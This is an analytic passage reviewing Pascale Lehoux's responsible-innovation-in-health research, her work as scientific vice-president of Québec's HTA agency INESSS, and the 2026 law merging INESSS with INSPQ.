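The August article applies the RIH framework to a single product, "pay-as-you-live" health insurance. This copies a form of car insurance in which a GPS device reports how the customer drives. The insurer supplies an app and sensors, and the customer shares data such as weight, heart rate, food, sleep and places visited. The insurer sends advice and sets targets. Customers who meet the targets, or make progress towards them, earn bonus points or a cheaper contract.

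In *Guiding Pay-As-You-Live Health Insurance Models Toward Responsible Innovation in Health*, Alami, Rivard and colleagues (2020) first object that pay-as-you-live insurance treats people's circumstances as choices. A single parent without childcare or someone with depression will find it harder to exercise, and healthy food may be too expensive or not sold nearby. These people already tend to be in worse health, and would also pay more for insurance under this model.

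The scheme also makes customers prove that they live healthily, by criteria they may not know. For example, it is unclear how an algorithm should treat a sport that strengthens the heart but injures the knees. The insurer may profit from the data, and in some jurisdictions could sell them to employers, life insurers or credit companies.

The largest worry is about solidarity. Collective insurance pools risks so that people receive care according to need. Once an insurer can see each person's risk, healthy customers have a reason to want individual prices, and the pool loses the people who were subsidising it. Alami and his co-authors suggest that public systems could move in the same direction, but they offer this as a hypothesis and have no data on whether it has happened.

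They propose keeping the technology but changing its purpose. For a person on a low income with type 2 diabetes, the app would also record working conditions, childcare duties, weekly budget, neighbourhood services and reading level, and set goals that fit these circumstances. It might find fresh vegetables on sale, suggest a safe walk to the shop and supply a recipe. The insurer would help pay for a phone and data plan and, with the customer's consent, share anonymised data with researchers. It would use the premium to reward customers for sharing data and for needing less intensive care, such as fewer hospital stays.

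This is a kinder product, but it needs even more intimate data than the original, from people with good reason to distrust the collector. The paper calls this a major challenge and asks for public involvement in governing the data. It does not address the problem that a premium that falls when people stay out of hospital still charges the sick more than the well, which was the original objection to pay-as-you-live insurance.

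### From principles to purchasing

Lehoux led the adaptation of the RIH Tool to digital products. In *A Comprehensive, Valid, and Reliable Tool to Assess the Degree of Responsibility*, Lehoux, Rocha de Oliveira and colleagues (2023) started from 56 existing tools for responsible digital technology, 82% of which came with no explanation of how they were developed. The team added three attributes: human agency, data governance and interoperability, meaning how well a product works with other systems. It also ruled out products that make money mainly by reselling data, deliberately deceive users, lack proper security or rely on biased datasets. The rule on biased datasets will be hard to apply because most medical datasets under-represent some groups.

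The team invited 799 experts to comment on the new tool; 26 completed the first round and 14 the second. Two team members then rated 25 products and agreed almost perfectly on nearly everything. But some start-ups had published so little that Lehoux filled the gaps in their files with material adapted from other developers' websites. This is acceptable when testing whether two people interpret the same evidence the same way, but it doesn't fix the shortage of evidence, which had already been the original tool's main weakness.

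To find out whether a willing hospital could act on such principles, Alami and Lehoux studied a large teaching hospital in Québec with over 14,000 staff, whose managers supported the study. Between March and July 2021, Alami interviewed 29 of the 42 people invited: 17 managers, clinicians and researchers, three specialists in purchasing or law, four patients and five technology suppliers. Lehoux, the second author, helped to select the participants, and questioned and refined his analysis. *To What Extent Can Digital Health Technologies Comply With the Principles* (Alami, Lehoux and colleagues, 2024) reported a wide gap between what people at the hospital believed in and what they could do.

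The hospital had 115 digital projects. Of these, 87 involved AI, including 62 for diagnosing, treating or monitoring patients. Only four of the 87 had become a lasting part of the hospital's work, and 64 were still in development or on trial. Managers said that clinical need came first in choosing a technology, but several interviewees described companies arriving with a product and looking for a use for it. One recalled the clinical team asking, "What problem do you want to solve exactly?"

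Many of the obstacles lay outside the hospital's control. Québec's rules forbid paying patients for involvement outside research, so the volunteers who advise on technology tend to be retired, educated or well off. One single mother from a poor area asked for grocery coupons in return for her help, and the hospital had to refuse. Adapting a device to clinicians' needs could require another regulatory approval that took months or even years, so some clinicians made changes without asking. Ministry funding favoured specialised treatment over simpler care.

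Suppliers' business models also caused problems. The hospital had to pay one company for access to its own data. A start-up withdrew its product after an investment fund bought it, because the hospital's needs were "too specific" to be profitable. Procurement law prevented the hospital from favouring companies with a social mission, and one non-profit supplier lacked the resources to gain entry to the hospital.

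This is good evidence of how rules and markets frustrate willing people, but it comes from one hospital during a pandemic, before ChatGPT was released. Managers supplied the first list of possible interviewees, and a co-author's department at the Université de Montréal's teaching hospital assisted the study, though the authors state that the team was independent. Five interviews with suppliers cannot support their claim that firms backed by venture capital "show no interest" in fair access to care, and the source they cite for it is their own earlier article.

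The environmental principle was the furthest from practice. Alami, Rivard, Lehoux and colleagues (2023) had pointed out in *Integrating environmental considerations in digital health technology assessment and procurement* that promoters present digital technology as a way to make health care greener, although the digital industry is itself highly polluting. At the hospital, interviewees generally agreed that environmental impact played no part in decisions about digital technology. Purchasing law did not list it among the criteria. The hospital could give a 10% preference to a greener supplier if two products offered the same benefit at the same price, which almost never happened. When the hospital set environmental criteria for one purchase, a bidder that failed to meet them sued, alleging that the hospital had written them to shut out competition.

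Nobody at the hospital had the expertise to measure a product's footprint, and one manager thought that regulators and HTA agencies should do it instead. *Environmental considerations in health technology assessments performed by Canadian agencies* covers 202 reports that Canada's Drug Agency and INESSS published or had under way between May 2023 and December 2024. Only 11 of the 167 completed reports took the environment into account, three of them from INESSS.

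## Scientific vice-president of INESSS since 2023

INESSS, Québec's HTA agency, lists Lehoux as a board member from 2018 to 2023. She became its scientific vice-president on 1 August 2023 and kept her post as full professor for 20% of her time (Lehoux, Ganache and colleagues, 2025, *HTA responsiveness to today’s challenges to health systems*). In 2024, HEC Montréal, the business school affiliated with her university, gave her its Gérard Parizeau Award.

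### What INESSS does

INESSS exists to promote clinical excellence and the efficient use of resources in health and social services. It advises the government, which makes the decisions. Much of its work concerns drugs. A manufacturer that wants public coverage submits its product to INESSS, which judges the product's value and recommends to the health minister whether to add it to the province's lists. *Rapport annuel d’activités scientifiques 2025-2026* (Chastenay, 2026) lists recommendations on 498 products in the year: 339 generic drugs, 156 innovative ones, two devices for administering drugs and one blood product. INESSS now sends its recommendations to the minister every two weeks, so that the minister can enter Canada-wide negotiations in time.

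INESSS also advises the ministry on how to organise services. The ministry wanted to make breast cancer screening easier to obtain for women aged 40 to 49, who currently need a prescription for it. INESSS considered the state of the service as much as the merits of the test. It recommended that the existing programme, for women aged 50 to 74, first reduce its delays and the rate at which it recalls women for further tests. The programme could then gradually include women aged 45 to 49, inviting them every two years. Any woman in her forties who wanted screening could get a referral after discussing the advantages and drawbacks.

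Clinicians use the institute's work directly too. Its guide to antibiotics for urinary infections had more than 158,000 downloads in 2025-2026.

Independence is one of INESSS's declared values, but the law requires it to submit a three-year plan of activities for the minister's approval, as INESSS explains in its plan for 2025 to 2028. A scientific vice-president therefore probably has more freedom over how the institute carries out its assessments than over what it assesses.

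### The direction of innovation

Lehoux wrote the 2025 article with five INESSS colleagues. Silva and Demers-Payette had worked with her on responsible innovation at the university, and Michèle de Guise is the institute's president and chief executive. The article is therefore an insiders' account of what they want HTA to become, which makes it more likely to affect practice, but it is not an outside test of RIH.

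They complain that HTA bodies have worked hard to keep up with the speed of innovation but have paid less attention to its direction. Since the 1990s, they argue, technology has followed a "supply-driven" path, set more by what developers offer than by what health systems need. This has produced powerful and costly tools such as medical imaging systems, surgical robots and tests that predict disease from biological markers. Most need expensive equipment and specialised staff, so they draw care into large hospitals and widen inequalities in health.

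A tool designed for a specialist also requires engineers, technicians and trained nurses, who have to keep up with every update and take their skills with them when they leave. Gene therapies that cost two million US dollars per patient make it extremely difficult for governments to decide consistently what to reimburse. Health care accounts for 4.6% of Canada's greenhouse gas emissions, and the country ranks second in the world for health-system emissions per person.

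To support this diagnosis on access, staffing and governance, Lehoux and her co-authors rely on a 2017 review by Roncarolo, Lehoux and others, in which service delivery, human resources and governance made up about two-thirds of 1,590 reported challenges. This count shows that researchers often write about staff shortages, but not that new technology causes them. Lehoux and her co-authors do adopt van Olmen's model of a health system as a set of interacting parts, and to that extent they accept the criticism that van Olmen and colleagues made in 2019. Some technologies, such as the pumps and dialysis machines in Lehoux's early research, instead kept patients out of hospital, but she and her co-authors do not weigh such cases against the robots and scanners.

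To examine the four problems, Lehoux and colleagues propose the attributes of RIH, including the three that apply only to digital products.

| Problem | RIH attributes | What an agency would examine |
|---|---|---|
| Equitable access | Health relevance; health inequalities; human agency (digital only) | Whether the technology meets a large unmet need, helps groups at higher risk and lets users act on their own goals |
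| Workforce | Inclusiveness; level and intensity of care; frugality; interoperability (digital only) | Whether developers responded to the needs of future users, whether less specialised staff can use the product safely, and whether it adds to their administrative work |
| Policy trade-offs | Ethical, legal and social issues; responsiveness; business model; data governance (digital only) | Whether means exist to mitigate the issues, how important the problem is to the health system, and how the company treats buyers and data |
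| Environment | Eco-responsibility | Harm at each stage from raw materials to disposal |

An agency that already weighs several kinds of value, as INESSS does, can add the attributes to its assessments. For instance, when it assesses a new way of organising treatment, it can consider whether the level of care involved is both safe and efficient. An agency that looks only at clinical benefit and cost can use the attributes when choosing topics to assess, by looking for the most important unmet needs in its region.

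Agencies also study products that have not yet reached the market. Lehoux and her co-authors suggest looking for ethical and regulatory gaps around CAR-T therapies, in which laboratories modify a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. They also suggest reporting on new contracts in which buyer and seller share the financial risk of treating rare diseases. This early work comes closest to the original aim of RIH because developers can still change the product. Evidence is also scarcest at this stage, and Lehoux and her co-authors acknowledge that uncertainty prevails.

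The article ends with three changes at INESSS that other agencies might copy. One is that the strategic plan for 2024 to 2028 draws attention to the problem of care that is both unnecessary and harmful to the environment. An unneeded scan may harm the patient, and it takes up staff time, wastes money and causes emissions. Avoiding such care is the most practical idea in the article because nobody has to trade health against the environment.

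The second change concerns early assessment. INESSS has worked with the ministry's innovation office, academic health centres and hospital HTA units on a shared vocabulary and a practical guide to judging value. The aim is for agencies to apply consistent criteria each time they reassess a product. Finally, INESSS is redefining its collaboration with university research centres so that they can share expertise and workload. Lehoux is well placed to arrange this because she works both at INESSS and in university research.

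The article's claims are modest. It presents RIH as a complement to HTA, leaves funding decisions to policymakers and calls the environmental attribute "a small step". It reports no assessment whose outcome changed because of RIH. An agency would also face the shortage of evidence that hampered the RIH Tool. INESSS has an advantage over a university team because manufacturers come to it for a recommendation, and it could ask them for the missing information. The article recommends dialogue with companies but does not propose making this information a condition of assessment.

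Much of the institute's daily work, meanwhile, is about getting medicines to patients faster. INESSS adjusted its procedures to support a government strategy for this, published in October 2025. It gives priority to files that Health Canada, the federal regulator, has singled out, including those in Project Orbis, an American-led partnership to speed up access to cancer treatments. Chastenay notes that the recommendations increasingly concern specialised, personalised and often expensive treatments, especially for cancer and rare diseases. The 2025 article criticises this trend, but INESSS has limited power to depart from it because it has to respond to manufacturers' submissions.

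### AI and the environment at the institute

Lehoux set out her position on AI as an INESSS official in a signed message in the 2025-2026 scientific report. She writes that AI tools must be tested and shown to improve the rigour, reliability, transparency and agility of INESSS's scientific work, while the institute continues to value its staff's expertise. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to introduce a tool. The statement is about how INESSS produces its own evidence, whereas her earlier research dealt mainly with AI in patient care. She does not specify how large the improvement must be or who would judge it.

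INESSS used generative AI for the scientific report under its directive on the responsible use of the technology, and states in the report that it remains responsible for the content, analyses and conclusions. Its methods staff are also considering AI systems as technologies to assess. They surveyed how other countries evaluate digital technologies and used the results to develop a checklist for judging a digital product's potential value. INESSS applies the same principles to these products as to any other intervention, with adjustments for features specific to digital technology.

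Another INESSS project is a tool for prioritising innovations, including technologies, clinical practices and ways of organising care. It is a spreadsheet with a user's guide, which INESSS intends for anyone involved in these decisions. Its structured procedure provides some of what Lehoux's early framework of social and political questions lacked.

Lehoux writes that INESSS has developed criteria for when to include environmental considerations in an assessment and which ones matter at each stage of an intervention's life. The criteria are meant to raise awareness and make action easier where a smaller footprint is compatible with care of equal quality. Few patients would object to that condition, but it makes the environment little more than a tie-breaker between equally good options. The Québec hospital that she and Alami studied also had such a tie-breaker and almost never had occasion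 to use it. Cutting unnecessary care is more promising because it doesn't depend on having two equally good options.

### The merger with INSPQ

INESSS is due to stop being a separate organisation in 2027. According to ASPQ (2026), a public health association, France-Élaine Duranceau, the minister who chaired the Treasury Board, introduced Bill 7 on 5 November 2025. Its many measures included merging INESSS with INSPQ, the province's public health institute, which advises on infectious diseases, immunisation, workplace and environmental health, toxicology and healthy living. The National Assembly passed the bill on 1 April 2026, and it received assent the next day.

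*An Act to reduce bureaucracy, increase state efficiency and reinforce the accountability* (Québec Official Publisher, 2026) sets out the terms of the merger. Some parts of the law took effect on the day of assent, but its last section delays the merger until 1 April 2027. The terms of office of both boards and both chief executives end that day. The clause does not cover vice-presidents, so Lehoux's position in the new institute is unclear. INSPQ's laboratories go to Santé Québec, the state corporation that runs the public health network.

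The union CUPE reported that more than 1,500 people had emailed Duranceau in under 36 hours asking her to stop the bill. Sonia Bureau, interim president of the union's provincial council for social affairs, warned that abolishing INSPQ would move resources from prevention to curative care. At the committee hearings, Olivier Jacques and Nathalie Clavel of the Université de Montréal presented a memorandum on the merger's risks. Twenty professors co-signed it, including several from Lehoux's university, according to CIRANO's *Bill 7 on the merger of INSPQ and INESSS* (2025).

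The fear is plausible even if everyone involved means well. Drug assessments have deadlines, and a manufacturer will complain if one is late. A late prevention study is less likely to draw complaints, because the people it would help are not yet ill. A manager who is short of staff will therefore be tempted to move people from prevention to drug assessments.

The government presented the Act as a way to reorganise the state's structures, simplify procedures and pool resources. To address prevention, the Act requires the new institute's plan of activities to "ensure a balance" between public health expertise and the clinical and efficiency work that INESSS does now. The government must also ensure that the members of the first board it appoints collectively have public health experience. The bill had proposed the name "Institut québécois en santé et services sociaux", but the Act instead adds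 "santé publique" to INESSS's existing name.

These provisions make prevention part of the institute's work, but the Act does not guarantee it a share of money or staff, and the minister approves the plan. Where possible, the institute must also send the minister its information about the state of public health and emerging problems before informing the public.

The merger could help or hurt Lehoux's own programme. Her 2025 article lists the lack of prevention among the main causes of inefficiency in health systems, and a single institute could more easily compare a new drug with a programme that prevents the disease. In her message in the scientific report, Lehoux takes no side, but mentions preliminary thinking about the challenges and benefits of a merger and promises a dialogue on scientific activities that might gain from closer ties. Both institutes' strategic plans remain in force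 until the new institute adopts its own, so the priority she helped give to the problem of unnecessary care should outlast INESSS for a while.

As of 5 December 2026, the merger has not taken effect, and the politicians who enacted it have left office. *Coups d'œil parlementaires* (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, 2026) reports that François Legault resigned as premier on 15 April 2026, two weeks after the vote, and that Christine Fréchette replaced him. By November the Parti Québécois was in government and was reconsidering another part of the health system, Santé Québec. *Un Santé Québec transformé ou aboli?* (Bergeron and Montminy, 2026) reports that on 11 November the health minister spoke of transforming Santé Québec, while the deputy premier insisted that the government would abolish it. If the government abolished Santé Québec, it would have to find another home for INSPQ's laboratories,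 and it could amend the rest of the merger at the same time. The latest dated evidence that Lehoux still holds her post is the message she signed in the scientific report after the Act received assent in April 2026.
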